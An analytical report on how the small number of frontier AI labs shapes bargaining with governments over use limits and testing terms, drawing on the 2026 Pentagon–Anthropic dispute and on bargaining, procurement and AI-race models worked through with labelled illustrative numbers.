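# How concentration among frontier AI suppliers shifts bargaining power over safety terms

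## The question, the parties and the terms in dispute

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. Few such companies exist, and governments want their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) signed contracts with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Over the following months it pressed all four to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official claimed that one lab had already agreed and that two others were more flexible than Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 it refused the clause,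 and the Pentagon took its business to the others. Anthropic could set the terms for its own model, but whether the Pentagon had to accept the exceptions depended on Anthropic's rivals.

The general question is whether having so few suppliers lets them hold a government to conditions on how it uses AI, or whether the government can escape those conditions by turning to just one willing rival. The reverse question is whether having few competitors lets suppliers refuse the testing and oversight that a government asks of them.

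### Use limits and assurance terms

Safety terms are contract terms about the safe use of a model, and either side may propose them. A use limit is a term the supplier sets to forbid the buyer certain uses. An assurance term is one the buyer sets to require testing, access, audits or continued availability from the supplier. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for whatever the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.

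Anthropic's exception for weapons is a use limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the reason was that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research on reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI, provides an example of an assurance term. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on.

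Supplier concentration may strengthen limits on use while weakening government testing. A lab can hold to a use limit only while the buyer cannot find an adequate rival that will sell without it, so having few suppliers should help a lab that wants such limits. It should also help a lab that would rather not open its model to government testers, since the buyer cannot threaten to go elsewhere. A sole supplier could therefore insist that its model never select targets and also decline the tests that would show how reliable the model is. A government that brings in more suppliers should have more say over testing and less reason to accept use limits. This prediction assumes that both kinds of term respond to market pressure much as prices do.

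The terms can also conflict. A lab may enforce a use limit through software that blocks forbidden requests, but such software gives the lab a means of preventing use, which agencies must rule out under NSPM-11. The official who spoke to Axios complained that Claude might unexpectedly block some military application.

Assurance is also difficult because the sellers know most about the product. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reproduces a passage from the July 2025 contracts that credits the labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and under which they are expected to help the Pentagon understand the risks of future models. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called the claim about their tradecraft dubious. Congress may add its own demands. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*,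 described a proposal for new reporting requirements on large AI contractors.

### How a government buys a frontier model

A government can contract with the lab itself. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to the four labs worth up to $200 million each (CDAO 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the office used prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. This flexibility leaves more for the parties to negotiate, including what the supplier may forbid. It also makes the resulting terms hard for outsiders to see. Biddle had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the paperwork described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and much of it arrived heavily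 redacted. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the military now runs on its classified networks.

The other route is through a cloud or software contractor. CDAO listed several such channels in the same announcement: an Army workspace built on Ask Sage's software, and models embedded in the department's own data platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. The lab's customer may then be the contractor, one step removed from the soldier or analyst who uses the model. The lab depends on others to learn how its model is used, which makes its use limits harder to police. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, they used Claude through Palantir. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive afterwards asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon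 or with industry partners.

Fewer suppliers are available on classified networks than on the open market. The Pentagon grades its computing environments by "impact level". Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is above it (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). To work on these networks, a lab needs government approval, a version of its model running inside the protected environment, and usually staff with security clearances. OpenAI said it at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards and systems were not ready (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the four labs with approval (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*, 2026).

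Other companies soon joined it. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for both classified levels with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists preventing "AI vendor lock" as one of the aims. However, the eight agreements do not provide eight interchangeable models, because Nvidia sells mainly chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell mainly cloud computing.

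### Concentration and bargaining power

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

If ten firms each have 10% of the market, each contributes 10² = 100 points and the index is 1,000. If two of them merge, their combined contribution rises from 200 points to 20² = 400, which raises the index to 1,200. Any merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

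The index depends on how the market is defined. If the market is frontier models on classified networks in February 2026, Anthropic had all of it and the index was 10,000, although it faced strong rivals everywhere else. The index also does not capture ties that stop short of a merger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its founders and core researchers, while Character.AI remained nominally independent.

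Most importantly, market shares don't show what a supplier is willing to sell. Four labs with 25% each have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500 whether all four insist on the same use limit or only one does. A government that wants to use a model for any lawful purpose would find no supplier without that limit in the first case and three in the second.

Monopsony is a market with one buyer, and buyer power is any buyer's ability to push terms in its favour. The US government is the only buyer of models for its classified networks, but it is not a monopsonist for frontier models in general, since labs also sell to companies and consumers. When only one lab was approved for those networks, that part of the market was close to a bilateral monopoly, in which one seller faces one buyer and terms depend on bargaining.

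The terms each side can hold out for depend on its outside option, meaning what it gets if the negotiation fails. The Pentagon's was the next-best model, minus the switching cost. That cost is the money, time and performance a buyer loses by changing suppliers. Before the break, the official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications. By September, about 90% of the move was complete, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

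The switch took more than half a year. Its effect on performance is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but his own department had ordered the switch, so he had good reason to praise it. Another official told the same reporter that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features missing from the military's platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

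Anthropic's outside option was the rest of its business. *Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company was then valued at $380 billion. On those figures alone, Anthropic could afford to lose the contract.

### The competing answers

Some hold that suppliers are so few that the state depends on them. This is a premise of NSPM-11, in which the White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, argues more broadly that Washington did not design the technology, cannot replicate it and "cannot easily walk away from" it.

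Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the government could find a more willing seller. He told Klepper and colleagues that Google, xAI and Meta had been willing to accept all lawful applications, "so the company's bargaining power here is limited".

Others think that the state's legal powers matter more than the number of suppliers. The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain federal systems and contracts, and later did so. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points to another power,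 draft procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Such rules would remove the use limit from negotiation.

Nguyen and Daniels disagree less than they seem to, because a state's dependence on an AI supplier varies with how long it has to find another. In the week Daniels spoke, the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks, but by autumn it had several. They mainly disagree about how often a state will need a model within weeks, and how far the second-best model will trail the best.

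The legal threat targets the supplier's outside option, meaning its business with other customers. As Kahn described it, no company doing business with the Pentagon would be allowed to use Anthropic's models. That penalty puts far more than a $200 million contract at stake, and it could work even against a supplier with no rivals, if the state could manage without the product. The Pentagon was also threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private production. Amodei saw a contradiction in treating Claude as both a danger and a necessity.

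### Refusing and prevailing

In this report, a supplier refuses when it gives up a sale to keep a use limit, and prevails when it makes the sale with the limit intact. Only prevailing is evidence of bargaining power, since any firm that can afford to lose the sale can refuse. A refusal changes what the government can do only if rival suppliers also refuse or cannot match the product.

According to Amodei, Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so in 2025 it sold its model with those limits in place. In 2026 it lost the Pentagon's business after keeping the same limits.

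OpenAI's case is harder to classify. It accepted "all lawful purposes" in February 2026 but said its own prohibitions still applied. Its published clause on weapons bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which appears to add little to existing rules. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, and that it supplies the model only through the cloud, which it considers unsuitable for such weapons. It obtained more on surveillance. Language added on 2 March rules out deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data, which Amodei had complained days earlier that the government may lawfully buy without a warrant. If that language is binding as written, OpenAI secured this restriction without refusing anything.

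The number of public refusals is therefore a poor measure of supplier power, because it includes cases where the lab lost and leaves out limits that labs won in confidential contracts.

### The evidence available

No single body of evidence covers the whole question. Bargaining theory predicts how the division of gains shifts with outside options and the number of sellers, but its assumptions may not hold for an AI lab with moral objections. Laboratory markets, in which volunteers trade for real money, can isolate the effect of adding a seller, but they leave out the state's legal powers and suppliers' convictions. Measures of the AI market show how many labs a government could turn to and how quickly the others catch up, but not what terms they would accept.

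The American defence mergers of the 1990s are a real case of a government buying from a shrinking number of suppliers. The data from them cover prices and contract types, so they are only indirect evidence about use limits. Audits of sole-source suppliers, the only firms able to fill a given contract, are more relevant to assurance terms, because auditors recorded what happened when the government asked these firms for information.

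The Pentagon's 2026 negotiations are the most direct test of use limits on frontier models, but they are a single episode in which market pressure, legal threats and political hostility acted together. Earlier refusals help to separate these causes. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, after staff protests in 2018, and the military's reliance on drone surveillance has since grown. Statutes and court rulings define what a government may impose regardless of market conditions, and competition law affects whether labs could agree to keep the same use limits.

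## What bargaining theory predicts

Bargaining theory offers a way to work out how much a use limit can cost a buyer before the buyer leaves. It also gives a reason to doubt that a strong supplier will use its bargaining power to secure limits, since it could charge a higher price instead. The worked example in this section is this report's own and uses made-up numbers. Each unit stands for a million dollars of value over the life of a contract.

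### The costliest limit a buyer will accept

Suppose a government already runs lab A's model, and a rival lab offers its own at the same price with no limits on use. A's model is better than the rival's by an amount *d*, and moving to the rival would cost the government *s*. A's use limit costs the government *r*, meaning the most it would pay to be rid of the limit. If the government stays with A it bears *r*. If it leaves, it gives up *d* and pays *s*. It therefore stays, and A prevails, when

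*r* ≤ *d* + *s*.

With *d* = 10, *s* = 15 and *r* = 20, staying costs the government 20 and leaving costs 25, so A keeps both the sale and the limit. If the rival improves until *d* = 5 and moving becomes easier so that *s* = 5, leaving costs 10, and A must drop the limit or lose the sale.

A government can do little about A's lead, but it can lower *s* by itself, by approving other vendors on its networks and training staff on their models before it next negotiates. Suppose the government in the first case had done this, cutting *s* from 15 to 5 while A's lead stayed at 10. Leaving would then cost 15, which is less than 20, so A would lose even though its model is as good as before. The government would bear 15 instead of 20, so the preparation is worth up to 5 for a single negotiation, and more if the government expects to negotiate again.

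This logic underlies the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies, which lower *s* for later disputes, whatever their effect on the dispute with Anthropic. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) goes further and proposes designing military systems so that any model in them can be replaced, arguing that procurement remedies alone leave the technical dependence in place.

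### When the price can move

The condition above assumes a fixed price. If the price can change, A could keep its limit in the losing case by offering a discount of 10, and a government that disliked a limit could offer extra money to have it removed.

The standard tool for bargaining over everything at once comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He imposed three conditions on the outcome. The bargainers do not settle for an agreement that both could improve on. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. And removing options that they would not have chosen anyway leaves the agreement unchanged. Only one agreement satisfies all three, the one that maximises

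(*u*₁ − *q*₁)(*u*₂ − *q*₂),

where *u* is what each side gets from the agreement and *q* is what it gets if talks fail. When money can change hands freely, the solution becomes simpler still. The two sides choose whichever terms make their joint gain largest, and then use a payment to share that gain equally.

For a use limit, let *c* be the lab's cost of dropping it, including the loss of staff who would resign and customers who would leave, and the money value of the lab's own objection. Keeping the limit costs the government *r*. The joint gain is larger with the limit whenever *c* is greater than *r*, so in that case the parties keep it, whichever side has more bargaining power. Bargaining power enters only through *q*, which affects only the payment.

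The table works through six cases. It assumes that the rival sells at cost and that A's costs are the same as the rival's.

| Limit's cost to the government (*r*) | Lab's cost of dropping it (*c*) | Lead plus switching cost (*d* + *s*) | Outcome | A's price above cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 25 | Sale with the limit | 8.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | Sale with the limit | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 25 | Sale without the limit | 18.5 |
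| 20 | 12 | 15 | Sale without the limit | 13.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | Sale with the limit | 2.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | No sale | – |

Cheaper switching lowers A's price by 5 whether *r*, the most the government will pay to remove the limit, is 8 or 20. A needs compensation of *c* = 12 to give up the limit, so with or without cheaper switching, the limit survives when *r* is 8 and is removed when *r* is 20.

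In the last row, both *r* and *c* exceed *d* + *s*, so no contract leaves both sides better off than parting. The price-only result therefore applies to contracts the parties sign, but does not guarantee that they will sign one. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon fits this row if each side cared about the limit more than the Pentagon needed Claude in particular. In that case, the break does not imply that either side made a mistake.

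If Nash's assumptions held, concentration would raise the price of a contract without changing its safety terms. That would undercut the idea that concentration strengthens use limits and weakens government testing. Suppose a test is worth 8 to the government and costs the lab 3. The government would get the test even from a monopolist, but would pay more for the whole package. Anyone who expects concentration to change the safety terms has to explain which assumption fails.

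### How much a weak alternative is worth

The table also assumes that the price shifts gradually with each side's outside option, which later theorists doubted. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which the two sides take turns making offers and either may leave after refusing one. In these models, an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what its owner would get by staying, because a threat to leave for something worse is not credible.

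Suppose A's model, with its limit, is worth 90 more to the government than having no model. With no rival and equal patience, each side gets 45. If the government finds a rival whose model is worth 40 after switching costs, Nash's formula with that rival as the fallback gives the government 65, which is 40 plus half of the remaining 50. In models with alternating offers, the government still gets 45, but if the rival's model is worth 85, it gets 85 and A keeps 5. In these models, a government that brings in a rival may gain nothing if the rival's model is too weak to use. Once the rival's model is good enough that the government would switch to it, the government gets the full value of any further improvement.

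In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions in the laboratory, and the one based on credible threats did well against the conventional one. But the result depends on the procedure. In a variant by Shaked, described in the 1989 survey, a party can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, and some equilibria then make a "final offer" believable. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic looks more like that variant than a patient exchange of offers.

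In these models, shares also depend on patience. When offers follow each other quickly, the side that delay hurts less gets the larger share. If delay hurts the government three times as much as it hurts the lab, the lab gets three quarters of the gain from a deal. A military with one approved model and an operation under way is in a hurry. Anthropic, which could afford to lose the contract, was in less of a hurry. A government that can wait for the next model release has much more power, even if nothing else about the market changes.

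### Why the terms may change anyway

Lawyers who negotiate contracts have long thought that bargaining power changes the terms as well as the price. Choi and Triantis (2024), in *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts*, try to explain why the lawyers might be right. They divide bargaining power into a lack of competition, an ability to dictate terms, and an ability to commit not to renegotiate, and study terms such as warranties and termination rights when neither side knows the other's valuation. Their earlier article, *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design*, calls the opposing academic view an "irrelevance proposition" and argues that it fails largely because of unequal information and the costs of negotiating.

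Private information is a serious problem in bargaining over use limits. The government knows what it plans to do with a model and the lab doesn't, especially on classified networks. The lab knows how many engineers would really resign. Each side gains by exaggerating. A lab whose true *c* is 12 will claim 30 in the hope of a bigger payment, and a government that believes the claim will never make the offer that would have worked. A government with no plans for fully autonomous weapons has a low *r* for a limit on them, but it may not want to admit this to a contractor.

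Taking positions in public adds to the risk that talks fail. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which each side commits to a position without knowing how hard it will later be to back down. Talks can then fail even when a deal would benefit both sides, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make failure less likely. Anthropic's published statement and the Pentagon's public threats both made backing down harder.

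Bargaining theory is harder to apply when one side regards a safety term as a question of who is in charge. Nash's theory assumes that a person can compare any outcomes, and that for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. This allows a sum of money to make up for a lost term. A government that holds that no company may restrict what the state lawfully does would accept no such sum, so its *r* is in effect infinite. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* interprets the 2026 dispute as one in which officials saw a private model's safety boundaries as constraints on the state. A lab can be equally unwilling to trade if it thinks a use is wrong. When neither side will trade, no price can settle the dispute, and the outcome depends on which side can do without the other.

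The people a use limit protects are also missing from the negotiation. Suppose that dropping the limit would benefit the government by 20, hurt the lab by 12, and do 40 of harm to people outside the contract. The two parties together gain 8 by dropping it, but everyone together loses 32. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to outsiders as common with AI and gives it as one reason companies may spend too little on reducing risk. Defenders of "any lawful use" can reply that an elected government represents the public, so its *r* should already include the public's interests, and a private company has no business counting them again. This reply works better for voters than for foreigners, and better where the law is up to date. Amodei complained that the law on commercially acquired data had not kept up with what AI can do with it.

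Finally, the price may not be free to move. The Pentagon's 2025 awards had the same ceiling for all four labs, although Anthropic's model came with limits. The labs may have been paid very different sums under those ceilings, but equal ceilings suggest that nobody was pricing the limits individually. A department that wants the same clause from every vendor has good reason not to price them separately, because the next lab will start by demanding any concession the last one got. When the price is fixed, the test is again whether *r* is at most *d* + *s*, and the number of good rivals directly affects the result.

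Little theory has been written specifically about labs and governments. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) uses social exchange theory, a sociological account of why people enter and leave relationships, and reports a lack of theory-based models for judging defence procurement. The closest formal treatment concerns commercial customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that negotiates an access fee separately with each of several competing firms, and applies Nash's bargaining solution to each pair. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output and bad advice, which firms can reduce by paying for more safety training, but not catastrophic risks.

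### Hold-up and second sources

The government in the example already ran A's model. When it signed its first contract, installing either lab's model would have cost about the same, so *s* was zero and A could have insisted only on limits costing the government up to *d* = 10. Once the government had built its systems around A's model, *s* rose to 15 and A could demand limits costing up to 25. Economists call this exposure hold-up. Oliver Williamson made it central to his account of why firms sign long contracts or merge. He argued that a buyer can start with many sellers to choose from and end up tied to one, because both sides have made investments that are worth little elsewhere.

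Either side can hold up the other. A lab that wants classified work has to pay for security clearances and a special version of its model, and it loses most of that money if the government then asks for new terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to agree on the limits at the start, while both sides can still leave without losing much. The continuity requirement in NSPM-11 is a remedy of this kind, written to protect the buyer.

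Tsoy's model contains a milder version of the problem. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety before it negotiates fees. By then the money is spent and customers take part of the benefit, so the provider may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. This is a point in favour of concentration for testing and reliability, since a provider with more bargaining power keeps more of the value its safety work creates. But it only helps with the kinds of safety that customers can see and will pay for, which do not include tests that might embarrass the provider.

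A buyer can defend itself against a dominant supplier by having a second source. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) studies a government that buys a new weapon in two stages. The firm that developed the weapon makes the first batch under contract. The government then holds an auction in which a second producer bids against the developer for the rest. The developer has an advantage because its costs fall as it gains experience and only it knows what they are. Anton and Yao looked for the contracts that cost the government least while giving the developer a reason to reveal its costs truthfully. Under those contracts, if the developer reveals high costs, the government may cancel the weapon and buy an alternative that costs even more.

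Walking away from a deal looks wasteful when it happens, but without that threat every developer would claim high costs. The same reasoning could justify a government switching from the best AI model to a somewhat worse one to discourage the next supplier from insisting on limits, even if the government loses more by switching than the dispute itself was worth.

Other theorists are less enthusiastic about second sources. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, found that a second producer is often of limited value and that society often does better with one. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* shows that splitting the work between two firms can lower the total expected cost when producers learn by doing and entry is expensive. But according to the theory in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, splitting production gives two bidders strong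 reasons to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they often are early in the life of a sophisticated technology. The equivalent for AI would be a government that splits its work between two labs and then finds that both want the same limits.

These models were built for weapons, where the second producer usually makes the same design. A second AI lab has already paid to develop its own AI model for other customers, so a second source is much cheaper to create than a second missile factory. This weakens the case against having one.

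In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that concentration on one side of a market tends to produce concentration on the other, as when large retailers emerge in response to large manufacturers. He called this countervailing power. A government has unusually strong countervailing power as a buyer because it can fund new rivals to its suppliers and approve them for its networks. However, two strong parties have no particular reason to protect anyone else's interests. A lab could, for example, grant a government unrestricted use in exchange for avoiding inspection.

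### One willing rival is enough

So far there has been one rival, which would sell without limits. With several, the government needs only one of them to be willing. If each of *n* rivals accepts "any lawful use" with probability *q*, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *q*)ⁿ and the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.4, each rival will probably refuse, but the government still finds a willing seller 40% of the time with one rival, 78% with three and 97% with seven. A lab may therefore lose even if most of the industry shares its principles. However, *n* includes only rivals whose models are good enough. With *r* = 20 and *s* = 15, the government will switch only to a model within 5 of A's. If it lowers *s* to 5 by onboarding rivals early, it will switch to any model within 15, so early onboarding also raises *n*.

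The assumption of independence is doubtful because the labs face the same administration, recruit from the same pool of engineers and read the same news. Suppose the political climate favours acceptance half the time, and each lab accepts with probability 0.7 when it does and 0.1 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of finding at least one willing seller falls to 62% with three rivals and 76% with seven. If the labs always made the same decision, the chance would be 40% regardless of how many there were.

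Differences between labs have the opposite effect. Three rivals that accept with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 also average 0.4, yet the chance that at least one accepts is 93%, mostly because one lab is very likely to accept. Labs do differ in practice. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that xAI released its Grok-4 model in 2025 without any published assessment of its potential for misuse, and produced one a month later. The industry's average attitude is therefore a poor guide for a government, which needs to consider only the most willing capable lab.

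Labs may also react to each other. Nobody seems to have modelled this for use limits, but economists have modelled it for the speed of AI development, where a lab that holds back also risks losing business to its rivals. The economists disagree about how rivals respond. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which presents a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too.

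*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. Below that threshold, the rivals speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to three times that value with three labs and eight times with four.

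If refusals worked the same way, one lab's refusal would encourage other labs to refuse in a very small market and tempt them to accept in a larger one. Procurement probably strengthens the temptation, because the refused customer has money to spend and an urgent need. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in the same month that Anthropic refused it, which is consistent with temptation but also with OpenAI having intended to accept all along.

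### Refusing together

Labs that deal with the government year after year might hold a limit jointly, each expecting that breaking ranks would cost it later. Suppose *n* labs all insist on the same limit and divide the government's business equally. If one of them drops the limit, it wins all the business for one period, after which the limits collapse and the labs compete their profits away. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. Holding firm is worth 1/*n* of the business in every period, or (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total, and defecting is worth 1. Each lab holds firm if

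δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To hold out, two labs need to value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's (δ ≥ 0.5), and four need to value it at least three quarters as much (δ ≥ 0.75). Most companies value it well above that, so on these figures four labs could hold out fairly easily.

Several features of government contracting make cooperation among labs harder to sustain. If contracts come up every three years and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, δ is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is too low for four labs to keep cooperating. An unusually large contract makes defecting more tempting, and if the one on offer is five times the usual size, four labs need a δ of about 0.94. Secrecy also helps a defector, and the Pentagon's AI contracts are hard for outsiders to see. If a lab's new terms stayed hidden for three periods, four labs would need a δ of 0.91.

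The formula's biggest weakness is its assumption that labs earn nothing once the limits collapse. A market without limits can be just as profitable as one with them. If the labs would go on sharing the same revenue after the collapse, a defector risks no money, and patience alone can't sustain the agreement. Joint refusal then has to rest on the labs' dislike of the forbidden use, or on customers and employees who punish whoever gives in. This makes agreements on safety terms harder to sustain than price fixing. Antitrust law may also forbid them.

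*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for the pace of development. It models two firms that choose continuously between pausing and racing while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms are more likely to hold back if they are patient or if running ahead is more dangerous for them. The danger deters racing because a firm that races may suffer the disaster itself. Use limits lack this deterrent, since a lab whose model picks targets for an army runs no comparable risk.

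### More labs and less caution

Race models describe how competition affects the precautions a lab takes before any buyer asks for them. They matter here mainly for assurance terms, because they predict how much cause for concern a government will have when it tests a model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level. Unlike in a purely commercial race, the teams also have a degree of enmity *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At *e* = 0 a team is indifferent to who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

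If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If every team's capability is public, the chance rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

The effect of adding teams reverses when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Frontier labs publish benchmark scores and watch each other closely, so the case where teams know each other's capabilities is probably closer to reality.

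A use limit resembles a precaution in that it makes a lab less attractive to this buyer. Enmity has a counterpart too, since a lab that thinks its rival would be a reckless military supplier has a reason to give up its own limits to keep the rival out. The lab's objection to the use itself gives it a reason to keep them.

In most recent models, more labs mean less caution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Spreading the pool over more firms shifts it towards speed, and past a critical number of firms they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In Gan's calibration, the chance of a catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These percentages should not be taken as forecasts, because he borrowed the 75% from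 another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The direction of the effect is more reliable, but not universal. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but also that firms may delay entering to learn from their rivals' experiments.

If these models are right, concentration gives each lab less reason to cut corners on safety, but it also gives the government less power to check whether a lab has done so. We can't tell from race models which effect is larger, because none of them includes a government buyer. Approving a third or fourth existing lab for government networks lowers *s* without changing the number of racing labs, so these models are no reason to object to it. Paying a new lab to enter the race would increase that number, which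 in these models gives each lab more reason to cut corners.

### Fewer suppliers, more reason to compel

Nash's bargaining model excludes situations in which one side can harm the other without its consent. A government can harm a supplier this way by compelling it to deliver or punishing it for refusing, and the number of rival suppliers affects how much the government would gain from doing either.

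Compulsion gives the government A's model without the limit. Otherwise, the government must either accept the limit and lose *r* or switch and lose *d* + *s*, so compulsion is worth the smaller of the two. Suppose *r* is still 20 and *k*, the government's loss from compelling A, is 12. This loss covers the litigation, the delay, and other companies' reluctance to work with the government afterwards. If *d* + *s* is 10, compulsion is worth only 10, so the government switches. If *d* + *s* is 25, compulsion is worth 20, so the government compels A. A now prevails only if *r* is no greater than either *d* + *s* or *k*.

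A bigger lead protects a lab's use limit from rivals, but beyond a certain point a larger lead adds no further protection, and the rest has to come from law and politics. A sole supplier can keep a limit that mildly annoys the government, but probably not one the government finds intolerable, unless the courts make compulsion difficult. The main objection is that a frontier model needs constant updates from people who may resign if their employer is forced to supply it, so the government may get much less than it wanted. This is a reason to think *k* is high for AI, at least over a period of years, though it matters less if the government needs the model for only a month.

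Unlike compulsion, punishing a supplier by blacklisting it deprives the government of the product, so the threat is most believable when a good substitute is ready. With *d* + *s* at 10 and *r* at 20, the government would rather leave anyway, so it loses nothing extra by blacklisting. With *d* + *s* at 100, it would give up 80 by carrying out its threat. A government should therefore lean towards compulsion when it faces one supplier and towards punishment when it faces several. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both at once, when it had no substitute ready but could expect one within months.

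Nash extended his theory to threats in a 1953 paper that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then bargain with those commitments in place. Suppose the government can do 50 of damage to A at a cost to itself of 5, with *d* + *s* at 25, *r* at 20 and *c* at 30. If the price can move, A keeps its limit and sells at 20 below cost. The threat changes only the payment, as the price-only result predicts. If the price cannot move, A loses 30 by dropping the limit or 50 by keeping it, so it drops the limit. A threat is therefore most dangerous to a use limit when the lab has nothing else to give up. Anthropic kept its limits and took the designation to court, which suggests that it valued them very highly or expected the damage to be temporary.

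## What laboratory experiments show about rival sellers

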